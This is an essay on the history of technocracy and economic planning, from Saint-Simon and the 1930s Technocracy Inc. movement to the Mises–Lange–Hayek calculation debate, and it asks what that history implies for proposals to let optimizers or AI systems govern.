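# What the history of technocracy and cybernetic planning shows about government by optimizer

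## The claim that administration can replace politics

Technocracy is rule by technical experts in place of politicians. It rests on an idea about two hundred years old, that if a society knows what it wants, working out how to get it is a matter of knowledge and calculation, and the people best at both should do it. French social theorists proposed this after the Revolution. North American engineers took it up between the world wars, Soviet and American mathematicians expressed it in equations, and from the 1970s officials in Chile and China applied parts of it using computers. By 2026 the argument was about giving AI systems final authority over government instead of having them advise it.

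An optimizer is any procedure that searches for the option scoring highest on a stated objective, whether a planning ministry or a computer program carries it out. These proposals share the claim that once people agree on the goal, governing is a technical problem, so a good enough optimizer makes political and ethical argument unnecessary.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin stated the claim in his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958 in order to attack it. "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means," he said, and experts or machines could settle those. Berlin accepted this reasoning but objected to people who expected that ends would one day be agreed. *The Administration of Things*, the historian Ben Kafka's history of the idea, opens by quoting the lecture.

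### From Saint-Simon to Kennedy

In 1816 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon declared that politics was the science of production and predicted that economics would completely absorb it. He divided society into workers and idlers, and counted manufacturers, merchants and bankers among the workers. According to Engels's summary in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific*, Saint-Simon wanted science and industry to lead, and bankers to direct production by regulating credit.

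Berlin and many others credited Saint-Simon with a slogan about replacing the government of persons by the administration of things. Kafka traces it to an 1822 essay that the young Auguste Comte wrote at Saint-Simon's request. Comte's sentence was "The government of things replaces that of men", and by "things" he meant more than goods and machines. He was following Montesquieu, who held that climate, religion, custom and law all govern people by limiting what they can do. A science of politics would discover these relations and then prescribe, as unequivocally as possible, what to do in each era. Comte opposed arbitrary power, whether a king or a majority held it.

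Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, gave the slogan its famous form and a different meaning. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), he wrote that under communism "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". The "things" were now what was being administered, above all production. Calculation plays almost no part in his reasoning. He argued that the state exists to hold down a class, so it dies out when classes disappear. Production then follows a plan that meets the needs of the community and of each individual. Engels does not say in this passage who would rank those needs when they compete.

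Later critics doubted that anyone could administer things without governing people. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, whom Kafka quotes, thought the totalitarian regimes had proved that a state must control all individuals to administer all objects. The American socialist Hal Draper held that Saint-Simon's own schemes were despotic and amounted to "the administration of men as if they were things". The objection is strong because a target for steel is also an instruction to steelworkers, and someone has to decide what happens to those who ignore it.

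President John F. Kennedy made a much more modest version of the claim at Yale University's commencement on June 11, 1962. He told the graduates that the sweeping issues of the past, such as slavery or the gold standard, had largely disappeared, and that the central domestic issues now concerned "ways and means of reaching common goals" (official text, *Address by President John F. Kennedy*, 1962). Later in the speech, reprinted in Mark Jamison's *What Would JFK Do?*, he said that fiscal and monetary policy in the sixties needed "technical answers, not political answers". He still called discussion essential and expected government and business to disagree, though dispassionately.

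One of Kennedy's examples weakens his argument. Senator William Proxmire, a liberal Democrat, had just recommended tight budgets and low interest rates, while the Bank for International Settlements, a conservative body of central bankers, had recommended flexible budgets and high interest rates. Kennedy concluded that political labels were no help. But by Kennedy's own account, Proxmire wanted to keep the economy going and the bankers wanted to control inflation, so they may have disagreed about priorities as well as about how economies work. His list of problems for sober discussion also included the barriers that kept minorities from education and employment on equal terms, although Americans in 1962 did not broadly share the goal of removing them.

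### A strong version and a weak one

Comte expected science to find society's goal, Engels expected revolution to end the conflict over it, and Kennedy thought Americans already shared it. The evidence bears differently on each claim.

In the strong version, the optimizer also finds the right goal. Saint-Simon had this ambition. He describes working down from the universe to the solar system to the human species to deduce the laws of social organization, in a passage that appears in *Saint Simon*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth. The strong version has no place for a legitimate opponent, because if science has established the goal, anyone who rejects it is mistaken. Kafka cites the historian Keith Baker, who called this view of knowledge "theocratic" because it makes departures from reason a kind of heresy.

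In the weak version of the claim, people set the goal and the optimizer does the rest, so ethics enters only at the start. Most modern proposals take this form, which is much harder to dismiss than the strong version. It assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that people can finish setting the goal before work on the means begins.

### What an optimizer has to be told

An objective function is a formula that scores each possible plan and so sets how much of one good to give up for another. A family choosing an apartment has one if it gives each apartment two points for every extra room and subtracts one point for every ten minutes of commuting. A constraint is a limit that a plan must stay within, such as the most rent the family can pay.

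For a long time, planners worked with constraints alone. In 1946 the mathematician George Dantzig was trying to mechanize the US Air Force's planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981) recalls in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that his first model had no objective function. He illustrates the difficulty with the example of assigning 70 men to 70 posts. Each man needs a post and each post needs a man, which makes 140 constraints, but these still permit 70 × 69 × … × 1 assignments, more than 10^100. Planners needed some way to choose among them, and in practice commanders issued "ground rules" based on experience. In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, Dantzig says he often heard that the goal was to win the war, but he could never find a direct relationship between that goal and the actions meant to achieve it.

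In 1947 Dantzig made the objective explicit, as a weighted sum to be minimized within limits on other weighted sums. This method, linear programming, also yields shadow prices, which measure how much the objective would change with one more unit of a scarce resource. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Dantzig says he counted replacing ground rules with objective functions among his main achievements, but it warns against crediting him with the concept itself.

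Kennedy's speech shows how much such a formula demands. He said that the national interest lay in high employment, expanding output, stable prices and a strong dollar. Written as an objective function, this becomes:

score = *a* × employment + *b* × growth − *c* × inflation + *d* × strength of the dollar

Kennedy named the four goods but gave them no weights. The ratio of *a* to *c* determines how much inflation the country should accept for a given gain in employment, and two economists who agree on every fact can still disagree about that ratio. Companies mostly avoid this problem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Planned Economies* (2021) that firms are given their objective, profit, whereas choosing one for a whole economy is "a hard, hard political problem". People may also be unable to make that choice in advance. Families, for example, often discover how much they mind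 commuting only after they have seen what the flats near work cost.

Feedback, the other basic tool, means measuring a system, comparing the result with a goal and correcting the difference, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback. A planner with good feedback can use a crude model, because errors show up and can be corrected, but the results then depend on accurate measurements.

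Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is used to reward or control people. A school paid by exam results, for example, may drill its pupils in past papers and teach them less. The economist Charles Goodhart coined the phrase at a conference in Sydney in 1975, and by his own account in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) he meant it as a joke. Central banks had noticed stable relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy and had begun to set monetary targets. The relationships then broke down, and the worst breakdowns were in the quantities chosen as targets. In his original wording, a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be real. It depends on the institutions in place when the data were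 collected, and a new policy changes those institutions.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and recent mathematical work clarifies when to expect it. Suppose that each plan's measured score is its true value plus an error. Searching for the highest score then selects for both value and error. If very large errors are common enough (a "long tail"), the winner of a long search may owe its score mainly to error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on this tail, and that pushing the measure too far can be useless or even harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true goal. They find that dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. So a more powerful optimizer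 does not necessarily make up for a bad measure, and with some kinds of error it does more damage than a weaker one.

### Three questions for every case

The historical attempts differ so much in method and setting that comparing them requires some common questions. One is where the information came from, because it is hard to get true, timely and detailed knowledge to whoever makes the plan (the information problem). Another is who chose the objective, because people want different things and somebody has to decide what to maximize (the objective-setting problem). A scheme can do well on one and badly on the other, since a planner with perfect data would still have to decide whether to build hospitals or tanks.

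It also matters why people accepted or refused the result. The standard distinction, from Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), is between input legitimacy, where people accept a government because they had a say in it, and output legitimacy, where they accept it because its results are good. Members of a tennis club, for example, may put up with a higher fee because they voted for it or because the courts have improved.

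Technocratic proposals rely on output legitimacy, but Scharpf's account of it supports them less than it may seem to. He asks what could oblige people to obey decisions they dislike. On the output side, his answer includes effective solutions to common problems, but also limits on what governments may do to minorities and individuals, independent courts, and office holders who answer to the electorate. A government with excellent growth figures and none of these safeguards would not meet his output standard, let alone his input standard.

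### Scott's general reading, and what cases can prove

The best-known general explanation of why such schemes fail is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, by the economist DeLong (1999), summarizes the book in full. Scott begins with German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce and Scotch pine. The owners grew rich for about a century. But clearing away underbrush and dead wood had depleted the soil, and because the trees were all of one age and species, storms and pests killed them together. Scott sees the same pattern in Tanzania, where Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. Many ended up on poor soil or far from their fields, and crowding encouraged cholera and livestock disease.

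Scott calls the outlook behind these plans high modernism, the belief that planners can use science to redesign a society from above. To do this, planners must simplify what they govern until it is "legible" from the capital, and so they lose the practical knowledge of local people. This is mostly an argument about information, and DeLong complains that Friedrich Hayek had made it decades earlier. One of Scott's examples shows that whether a plan failed can also depend on whose objective is used to judge it. Soviet collective farms were very inefficient producers, but they served the state well as a means of taking grain and controlling the countryside.

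Scott says that the tragic cases combine legibility, high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* likens this to blaming a wildfire on brush, drought, wind and "a committed arsonist". On this view, the book should have been a critique of authoritarianism first. Some of Scott's own evidence supports this objection. In Tanzania, people made the campaign less destructive than it might have been by fleeing, smuggling and dragging their feet. The forests are evidence against it, since ignorance was enough to ruin them without a dictator. These cases suggest that planning from a distance produces errors that unchecked power turns into disasters.

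It is also doubtful that Scott's planners did much optimizing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) describes high modernism, as Scott presents it, as an aesthetic taste passed off as science. The official who planned the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg drew a neat, straight line across an empty plateau, far from the populated Marne valley, when a competent calculation of traffic would have led to a different route.

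These difficulties affect the whole historical record. A coup ended Chile's experiment. The Soviet and Chinese plans belonged to one-party states, and Soviet planning also went through a world war. No one can rerun them under an elected government in peacetime. The choice of cases is also skewed. DeLong asks why Scott opened with German forestry rather than the English agricultural revolution, in which systematic experiments taught farmers how to keep land productive. Historians are drawn to disasters, and working power grids and dams, which Shalizi cites as examples of unavoidable planning, mostly go unnoticed.

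A case can refute a sweeping claim and show in detail how a scheme broke down, but it cannot establish how often such schemes fail. Successes need the same caution. Kennedy pointed to a decade of growth in Western Europe as proof that governments could solve technical problems without ideology. Scharpf agrees that Western democracies learned to control economic crises after the war, but he says they could because they still controlled the movement of goods and capital across their borders. He adds that Scandinavia, West Germany and the United States each chose a different model through its own politics.

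## The technocracy movement in North America, 1919 to 1940

In January 1919 William Henry Smyth, a consulting engineer and inventor in Berkeley, California, coined the word "technocracy" in an essay that he reprinted in *Technocracy* (1921). He used it to describe how the United States had run its economy during the First World War, when the federal government drew scientists, technicians and skilled workers into a single national effort. Smyth could think of no earlier government like it. He wanted to keep the arrangement in peacetime, under a National Council of Scientists that would stand above every other national institution.

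Smyth saw that peace would be harder to organize than war. The war had given the country a purpose that nearly everyone accepted, but in peacetime the same organization would need a new purpose. He wrote that choosing it was a matter for "consensus" and left the question out of his inquiry.

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), a collection of magazine essays, the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that engineers should take charge of industry. They already ran it from day to day, he wrote, but owners who took no part in the work decided how much it produced. Firms held output below capacity to keep prices up, and they spent heavily on salesmanship, which by his estimate accounted for half of what consumers paid. He thought output would rise by several hundred per cent if technicians managed industry for "maximum production of goods and services", but he offered no calculation for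 this figure. "Maximum production" is also an incomplete objective, because it gives no way to weigh one good against another, such as shoes against bicycles.

Veblen called the new government a "soviet of technicians". A small council of experts on resources, transport and distribution would run industry, with economists to advise them, and nobody trained in business could hold a responsible post. The engineers would take power by going on strike, since a few weeks without them would stop the country's factories. They could run industry afterwards only if the public tolerated them and workers in transport and heavy industry actively backed them. To keep that support they would have to look after people's material welfare, so their authority would have rested on the results they delivered, which is known as output legitimacy.

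Veblen opened the chapter by promising to show that there was "no fear, and no hope" of such a revolution, though readers have often thought he was predicting one. He said Americans admired businessmen and thought of technicians as "a somewhat fantastic brotherhood of over-specialized cranks".

### Howard Scott and the craze of 1932

Late in 1919 a small group in New York formed the Technical Alliance to measure waste in American industry. Its organizing committee included Veblen, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz and the physicist Richard Tolman, with Howard Scott as chief engineer. These names come from an undated leaflet that the geophysicist M. King Hubbert later described in testimony reproduced in LittleSis' *Technocracy, Inc*. Scott was a forceful talker from Greenwich Village who said little about his past. The group broke up in 1921 before finishing its survey. The Brooklyn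 Rail's *Technocracy 2.0*, a February 2026 essay, attributes the breakup to the boom of the 1920s, when few people saw any need for rule by technicians.

The Depression gave Scott a second chance. Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, lent him a room there, and with Hubbert's encouragement he restarted the energy survey. The researchers distrusted prices, so they charted output, labor and energy in physical units. According to LittleSis' *Energy Survey of North America*, Scott told the American Statistical Association in June 1932 that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 and fallen since, while production kept growing. To people who had just lost their jobs, this seemed to explain why they were out of work.

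By August hundreds of letters were arriving from universities, labor organizations and civic leaders. Technocracy clubs sprang up that winter, when at least a quarter of American workers were unemployed. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* estimates that the clubs may have had 250,000 members at their height. A Manhattan dance hall named a dance after technocracy. Time's *Technocracy's Week* reported that a patrolman in Chicago overheard two men arguing about technocracy and arrested them as "Reds".

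Reporters then began to ask who Scott was. Time's *Technocrat* found that none of the editors and businessmen he had impressed could say where he had studied or whom he had worked for. His colleagues in the Technical Alliance had wrongly believed that he held a doctorate from a technical university in Berlin. On January 13, 1933, he tried to answer the doubts in a speech at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before 400 guests and a national radio audience. In the speech, which American Heritage calls "a grave mistake", he rambled and said that technocracy did not have to answer its critics.

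Columbia dropped him within weeks, after the public learned that $5,700 a month in unemployment relief was paying for research that predicted permanent unemployment. The university's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, said that Columbia had no more to do with technocracy "than it has with the Fourth Dimension", according to Time's *Technocrats Expelled*. Rautenstrauch and his colleagues withdrew and promised to continue the research under another name.

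The movement split between Technocracy Inc., which Scott founded, and a rival body, the Continental Committee on Technocracy. The press report *Technocrats Today* (1933) notes that the Committee claimed 250,000 members and stressed that Scott had no connection with it. Technocracy Inc. lasted longer and was strongest on the Pacific coast and in western Canada. Its members wore gray suits, drove gray cars and greeted one another with a salute.

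In June 1940, with the war in Europe going badly, the Canadian government banned Technocracy Inc. along with a dozen other organizations, including the Communist Party and Jehovah's Witnesses. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told the House of Commons that one of Technocracy Inc.'s aims was to overthrow the government by force. Scott believed that his scheme for "total conscription", which would have drafted wealth and industry as well as people, had provoked the ban. Police padlocked the Winnipeg branch and carried off its records and furniture. In Regina, a chiropractor named J. N. Haldeman stood trial for belonging to an illegal organization and was acquitted. Argyle (2018), in *The Last Utopians*, found no conviction that survived appeal. Nobody produced evidence that the movement had advocated violence, and the government lifted the ban in October 1943 without explanation.

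### How the system would have worked

Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), written largely by Hubbert, covers physics, minerals, growth curves and money in its first twenty lessons. It turns to government in Lesson 21, which describes the new order for all of North America and is available in the On Line Technocracy Study Course project's *The Design* (2010).

Every product takes a measurable amount of energy to make, and the technocrats' plan treated this energy as the product's real cost. In their example, driving a Ford fifteen miles uses about a gallon of gasoline. A central board called the Continental Control would estimate how much energy the continent could use over the next two years, then subtract what new factories, roads, houses, hospitals and schools needed. It would divide the rest equally among all adult men and women. Each person's share, for example 100,000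 kilocalories a day, would be their income.

People would receive this income as energy certificates, similar to personal checks. Only the named holder could use them, and they would expire after two years, so nobody could save, lend or steal them. The technocrats chose two years because the continent's full production cycle, including tropical crops such as Cuban sugar cane, takes somewhat longer than one year.

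To buy something, a customer would sign and hand over a certificate. A clerk would punch it with the item's catalog number, the quantity and the energy cost. The certificate already showed the customer's sex, district and job, so the canceled certificates would give headquarters a daily count of who was consuming what. The technocrats compared this to the instrument panel of a power station. Factories would adjust production to match consumption, and the two-year energy budget would set only an upper limit.

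Planners would learn what people wanted from what they took off the shelves. This is feedback of the kind a thermostat uses, and it is the best part of the design. The government would also hold a record of every purchase.

The technocrats wanted each industry's staff to run it. They expected 50 to 100 "Functional Sequences", such as transportation, textiles and public health, in which superiors appointed and promoted everyone below them. When the head of a Sequence left, the next most senior officers would nominate candidates and the Continental Control, made up mainly of Sequence heads, would pick one. The Control would also choose the Continental Director from its hundred or so members, and he would serve until retirement unless two-thirds of them voted to remove him. There would be no elections, parties or juries. Numbered rectangles of latitude and longitude would replace the states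 and provinces, with New York City in number 7340. James C. Scott later found a similar tidy geometry in high-modernist plans.

The plan also contains a rule for choosing between designs. Engineers would minimize the energy cost of each unit of service, which Technocracy Inc.'s *Study Course Synoptic*, a later condensed version, illustrates with three tires:

| Tire | Energy cost to make | Miles of service | Energy cost per 1,000 miles |
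|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 20,000 | 5 |
| Better | 120 | 30,000 | 4 |
| Very durable | 600 | 100,000 | 6 |

The middle tire is the best choice, and the most durable one wastes energy. This method is sound engineering as long as the tires differ only in how long they last. If one also grips better in the rain, somebody has to decide how much energy a safer tire is worth.

### Two goods with the same energy cost

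The technocrats said that energy cost "has no value connotations whatsoever" and regarded this as an advantage over money. But because energy cost does not measure value, planners cannot decide what to produce from energy accounts alone.

Suppose a dry district makes saucepans and crates of tomatoes, and each takes 10,000 kilocalories to make, a tenth of a day's income. A crate of tomatoes needs 100 liters of water and a saucepan needs 10. The district can use 10 million kilocalories and 55,000 liters of water a week. At these prices, the residents want 800 crates and 200 saucepans a week.

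| Crates | Saucepans | Energy (kcal) | Water (liters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 10 million | 82,000 | Matches demand, but needs 27,000 liters too many |
| 500 | 500 | 10 million | 55,000 | Possible, but 300 crates too few and 300 saucepans too many |
| 200 | 800 | 10 million | 28,000 | Possible, but 600 crates too few and 600 saucepans too many |

The energy column is the same in every row, although one plan is impossible and another fills the shops with unwanted saucepans. Managers with records of purchases would see the saucepans piling up and cut production to 200, leaving enough water for 530 crates of tomatoes. But people would still want 800. The district would have 2.7 million kilocalories to spare and no water. Tomatoes would still cost the same as saucepans, so nobody would have a reason to buy fewer of them. Officials would have to ration tomatoes or let people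 line up for them. They could instead raise the price until demand fell to 530 crates, but then the certificates would no longer measure energy and would work much like money.

A technocrat could reply that the district should pump in more water and add the energy used for pumping to the energy cost of tomatoes. That works where more water is available. But the first extra liters might come from a nearby river and later ones from a distant lake. The energy cost of a tomato would then depend on how many tomatoes people wanted, whereas according to the Study Course, only a change in the production process can alter it. And if another town also needs the river, energy accounting can't settle which town should have it. By then, economists were already debating the wider question of whether anyone could plan an economy without money.

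The technocrats' main answer was that scarcity would end. They expected incomes to be larger than most people would find it convenient to spend, so nobody would have to choose between tomatoes and saucepans. Yet under their plan, the Continental Control would set aside energy for hospitals, roads and schools before anyone received a certificate. Every hospital it approved would leave less for everything else, so the Control would be weighing one good against another without asking the public.

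The Study Course argues that technological progress was heading toward high output and little labor, and that whether individuals "may prefer that goal or some other is irrelevant". In this strong version of the technocratic claim, the experts discover the goal as well as the means.

### Idle factories and the case for the defense

The technocrats were right that millions of people needed goods and work while the plants that could have supplied both stood idle. Technocracy Inc. measured this idle capacity with the load factor, a machine's actual output as a share of what it would produce running at full power around the clock. Power stations reached about 30 or 40 percent, and most factories ran a single shift or were shut. The technocrats were also partly right about the cause. Plants ran only when they had orders, and buyers together had too little money to order everything the plants could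 make.

The economy could recover without abolishing money. The New Deal put people back to work with money and prices still in place, and war production then revived industry further. Argyle links the public's fading interest in technocracy to the recovery under Roosevelt. He also thinks Scott underestimated how many new jobs technology would create, especially for people who work with information.

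Some of the idle capacity that Technocracy Inc. wanted to eliminate was useful. It complained that the average car ran for about an hour a day, and calculated that a tenth of the cars would be enough if each ran for twelve hours a day. But people tend to travel at the same times, and a parked car is useful to its owner because it is there when needed. Technocracy Inc. proposed dividing workers into seven groups with staggered days off, so that roads, beaches and factories would be equally busy every day. If a husband and wife landed in different groups, moving one of them would be "a mere administrative detail". The plan would have abolished the shared weekend to raise the load factor, and nobody had asked people whether they wanted this.

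Defenders denied that this amounted to dictatorship. In The Technocrats' Magazine (1933), Scott said that technocracy meant government by science and had "no connotation of dictatorship by the technician". The Study Course cites the Bell Telephone system, where about 300,000 people were appointed to their jobs and nobody voted on wiring diagrams. John Darvill, a Canadian who joined after the Second World War and later sat on the movement's continental board, told Argyle that airline passengers do not vote on who flies the plane. That is a good argument for qualified pilots, but passengers still choose their destination when they buy a ticket. Present-day members partly concede this by proposing referendums on non-technical matters, but someone would still have to decide which matters are technical. The number of hospitals, for example, is a question of both medicine and priorities.

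### Why the movement failed

Critics attacked the technocrats' numbers early. In December 1932, the statistician and business analyst Roger Babson called technocracy "bunk and nonsense" and said that blaming machines for the Depression was a lie. Rautenstrauch replied that Babson had not studied the data, according to the newspaper report *Technocracy* (1933). Popular versions of the technocrats' message were much harder to defend. The cover of *The Technocrats' Magazine* presented a choice between thirty million unemployed in 1933 and $20,000 a year for every family. Thirty million would have been more than half of the American labor force. Scott's lack of credentials then hurt him more than it would have hurt an ordinary politician, because he was asking for power on the grounds of expertise.

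The movement also had no way of getting into government. Veblen had described one, a strike by engineers with popular backing, but too few engineers joined Technocracy Inc. for it to carry out such a strike. Its members mostly waited for the "price system" to collapse by itself. In October 1939 Scott told an audience of 1,500 in Winnipeg that this would happen within four years. In *The Technocrats 1919-1967*, Adair (1970) compares the technocrats at some stages to religious groups that expect the end of the present age, and argues that people who think a new order is about to arrive tend to do less to bring it about. He concludes that the movement had no discernible social or political effect on the wider society.

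Even with a route to power, the technocrats had no good answer to who would appoint the engineers. *A Totalitarian Fantasy* (Temple, 1944), a socialist critique, describes the attack on democracy as the political idea they returned to most insistently. They wanted to replace democracy with a system modelled on the Bell telephone company, whose engineering departments soon discovered a bad appointment because the person could not do the job. But the Study Course acknowledges that Bell's engineers worked under directors and financiers, who judged the company by its dividends. The technocrats' plan removed the directors and financiers and put no outside judge in their place. A telephone engineer can see from a dead line that he has made a mistake, but no comparable test could show a Continental Director that he had built too few hospitals. Only the Control could remove him, and the Control filled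 its own vacancies. The Study Course expects Technocracy Inc.'s own organization to develop "spontaneously" into the new government, so the movement's officers would have appointed themselves to the first posts.

Interest in the movement revived in 2025 and 2026, as the heads of American technology companies drew closer to the federal government. The Brooklyn Rail compares the technocrats with the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and with Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, who argued in a 2025 book for merging the technology industry with the state. It also includes the writer Curtis Yarvin, who wants a monarch to run the country as a chief executive runs a company. Elon Musk is often mentioned too because Haldeman, the Regina chiropractor, was his grandfather, though that is weak evidence of Musk's own views.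 Both groups would give power to a technical elite that voters cannot remove, but their economic aims are very different. As The Brooklyn Rail notes, today's executives want to preserve capitalism, while Technocracy Inc. wanted equal incomes and the end of money, and Veblen would have barred anyone with the executives' business experience from office.

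## The argument over economic calculation, 1908 to 1945

The technocrats had no good way to choose between tomatoes and saucepans when both took the same energy to make and water was short. Economists had been arguing since before the First World War about the more general problem of whether a government that owned the land and the factories could work out what to produce, and how, without a market to set prices.

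### Barone's Ministry of Production

The Italian economist Enrico Barone gave the problem a full mathematical treatment in 1908. His article appears in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning*, by Pierson, Mises and colleagues (1935), edited by the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. Barone imagined a Ministry of Production that takes over land and capital, abolishes money and lets people choose freely what to consume. The ministry still has to fix rates of exchange between goods, which Barone called equivalents, so that people know how much bread or cloth they can take from the state shops in return for their work.

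Barone wanted to know which equivalents would serve people best. By his test, the ministry has reached the "collective maximum" when the losers from any further change would lose more than the winners would gain, so that the winners could not fully compensate them. He could not tell the ministry to maximize total output, as Veblen later proposed, because nobody can add liters of grain to liters of wine.

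To get there, the ministry must make every good at the lowest possible cost and set its equivalent equal to that cost. For a loaf of bread, this gives an equation:

price of a loaf = (land per loaf × price of land) + (labor per loaf × price of labor) + …

Each resource has an equation too, since the amount that all industries use must equal the amount available. Together with people's demand for each good, these equations are just enough to determine all the equivalents. The same equations describe an economy under perfect competition. Barone concluded that prices, wages, interest, rent and profit would all return, "though maybe with other names". A state that charged nothing for the use of its land because everyone owned it would only encourage people to waste it.

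Whether the ministry could solve the equations depended on production technology. If every good required inputs in fixed proportions, officials could ask all citizens what they would take at various equivalents and calculate the rest. Barone thought this would be a huge job but a conceivable one. But in practice, producers can use more of one input and less of another, and they find the cheapest mix only by building full-sized plants and seeing which ones fail. So although Barone showed that planning was possible in theory, he thought it impossible to solve the equations on paper in advance. Bradley and Mosca (2014), in *Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'*, observe that Barone's article is often cited but in recent years has seldom been read.

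Barone's equations also don't determine who receives the income from the state's land and capital. He assumed that the community would divide it by "ethical and social criteria". The equations work for any division, so they can describe efficient production in an equal society or a very unequal one.

### Neurath, Mises and the missing unit

The Austrian economist and philosopher Otto Neurath wanted to plan the economy without any common unit. He had studied how governments at war allocate food and fuel in physical quantities, and in 1919 he briefly ran the planning office of revolutionary Bavaria. His 1919 book, cited in Hoff's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society* (1949), has a German title meaning "through the war economy to the economy in kind". He proposed that planners draw up several complete plans in tons of coal and hours of work, and that the people's representatives compare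 them as wholes.

Neurath rejected a single unit because some choices involve things that people cannot measure on one scale. In a later example, he asked whether a society should save coal or human effort. Burning more coal spares workers today but may leave their descendants cold. The right choice depends partly on forecasts, such as whether solar heat will replace coal, and partly on how much the living owe people not yet born. Those people cannot bid for coal in today's market, so the price of coal cannot settle the question.

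Ludwig von Mises, an economist in Vienna, replied to the socialists in a 1920 paper that Hayek later included in his volume. He accepted more of Neurath's point than their quarrel suggests. If a new waterworks would spoil a waterfall, he wrote, the accounts can include the lost tourist traffic but not the lost beauty, which people have to weigh against the water themselves. He thought they could do this directly, and that a socialist community could also decide without calculation whether it preferred 1,000 hectoliters of wine or 500 of oil.

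Mises thought the difficulty began after planners had decided to make the wine, when they had to choose how to produce it. He gave the example of a proposed railway that would make transport cheaper but take labor, iron, coal and machinery to build. A private company can compare the money saved with the money spent. Planners working in physical units can list what the railway would save and what it would use up, but they cannot subtract one list from the other. Mises held that the missing prices could come only from owners trading with each other. Consumer goods might keep their prices under socialism, since people could still swap one cigar for five cigarettes. But if the state owns both the coal mines and the steelworks, coal passes between them without a sale and so has no market price.

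Socialists had often proposed labor time as the common unit, and Mises showed why it fails. Suppose two products each take ten hours of work in total. One needs eight hours plus two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract, and the other needs nine hours plus one unit. Labor accounts would give them the same value, although one uses twice as much of a scarce material. The technocrats' energy accounts later had the same flaw.

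Mises's conclusion that "Socialism is the abolition of rational economy" goes further than his argument. He conceded that an unchanging economy could manage without calculation, and he showed only that planners need some common measure of cost, which might not have to come from a market. But he had found the weak point in Neurath's scheme, which is that representatives who can compare three or four complete plans still can't debate every smaller choice, such as whether to use copper or aluminum wire.

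Mises and Neurath were largely answering different questions. Mises asked how to choose the means once people know what they want, while Neurath asked how to choose between aims that have no common measure. For example, a government that accepted everything Mises wrote about iron and coal would still have to decide whether to save a waterfall.

### One round of Lange's procedure

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who moved to the United States in the mid-1930s, gave the best-known answer to Mises. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, in 1934 he and Marek Breit had outlined a socialist economy in which the state ran each industry as a monopoly. Lange changed the design in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936), whose second part followed in 1937.

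In the new version people choose their own jobs and buy what they like, so labor and consumer goods have real markets. The state owns the means of production, and a Central Planning Board announces prices for machines, land and materials. *Capitalism as socialism*, a later critique, calls these "accounting prices". Managers must take them as given, as a small farmer takes the price of wheat. They choose the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.

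The board can find equilibrium prices without solving Barone's equations. It can start with any prices, then raise the price of whatever runs short and lower the price of whatever piles up. The French economist Léon Walras had described markets reaching equilibrium in this way and called it *tâtonnement*, or groping. Barone's ministry was to find its interest rate by a similar method, announcing a rate at random, seeing how much people saved and adjusting the rate.

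The dry district from the discussion of energy accounting shows how this works. It has 55,000 liters of water a week. A crate of tomatoes needs 100 liters and a saucepan needs 10, and each also takes $10 worth of labor and materials. Suppose residents want 800 crates at $10 each, 60 fewer for every dollar added to the price, and 200 saucepans whatever the price.

| Round | Water price per liter | Price of a crate | Crates wanted | Water needed (liters) | What the board sees |
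|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.00 | 800 | 82,000 | 27,000 liters short |
| 2 | 5 cents | $15.00 | 500 | 52,000 | 3,000 liters left over |
| 3 | 4.5 cents | $14.50 | 530 | 55,000 | Supply meets demand |

The board first gives water away and runs 27,000 liters short. It then tries a price of 5 cents, which adds $5 to the cost of a crate and 50 cents to the cost of a saucepan. This is slightly too high, so the board lowers the price to 4.5 cents, without needing to know why residents like tomatoes.

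The price of water also lets managers compare methods of production, which Mises thought impossible without private owners. Suppose a farm could save 40 liters per crate with drip irrigation that costs $1 per crate. While water is free, the equipment wastes money. At 4.5 cents a liter, it saves $1.80 of water per crate, so the manager installs it without having to explain irrigation to the board. The farm then needs less water, and the board must adjust the price again.

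This example is easier than a real economy because only one price is wrong. When many are wrong, correcting each one changes the demand for other goods. The board can also overreact. If it had jumped to 10 cents in the second round, residents would have wanted only 200 crates, leaving 33,000 liters unused, and going back to zero would have brought back the original shortage. Lange later admitted that he had simply assumed the process would settle.

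Even so, his reply seriously weakens Mises's claim that only owners can create prices for capital goods. To a manager, a price is a rate at which he can exchange one thing for another, and a public board can announce such a rate, though it remained doubtful whether the board's prices would be any good.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Hayek had objected to planning by trial and error before Lange published his scheme. In the closing essay of the volume by Pierson and colleagues, he pointed out that almost any price change requires hundreds of others, and that markets make such changes every hour. A board also has to set prices for classes of goods, such as lathes of a certain model, but two such lathes may differ in wear and location, so a buyer would pay different amounts for them. Hayek argued that the board would have to treat almost every machine as a separate good to match the efficiency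 of a market.

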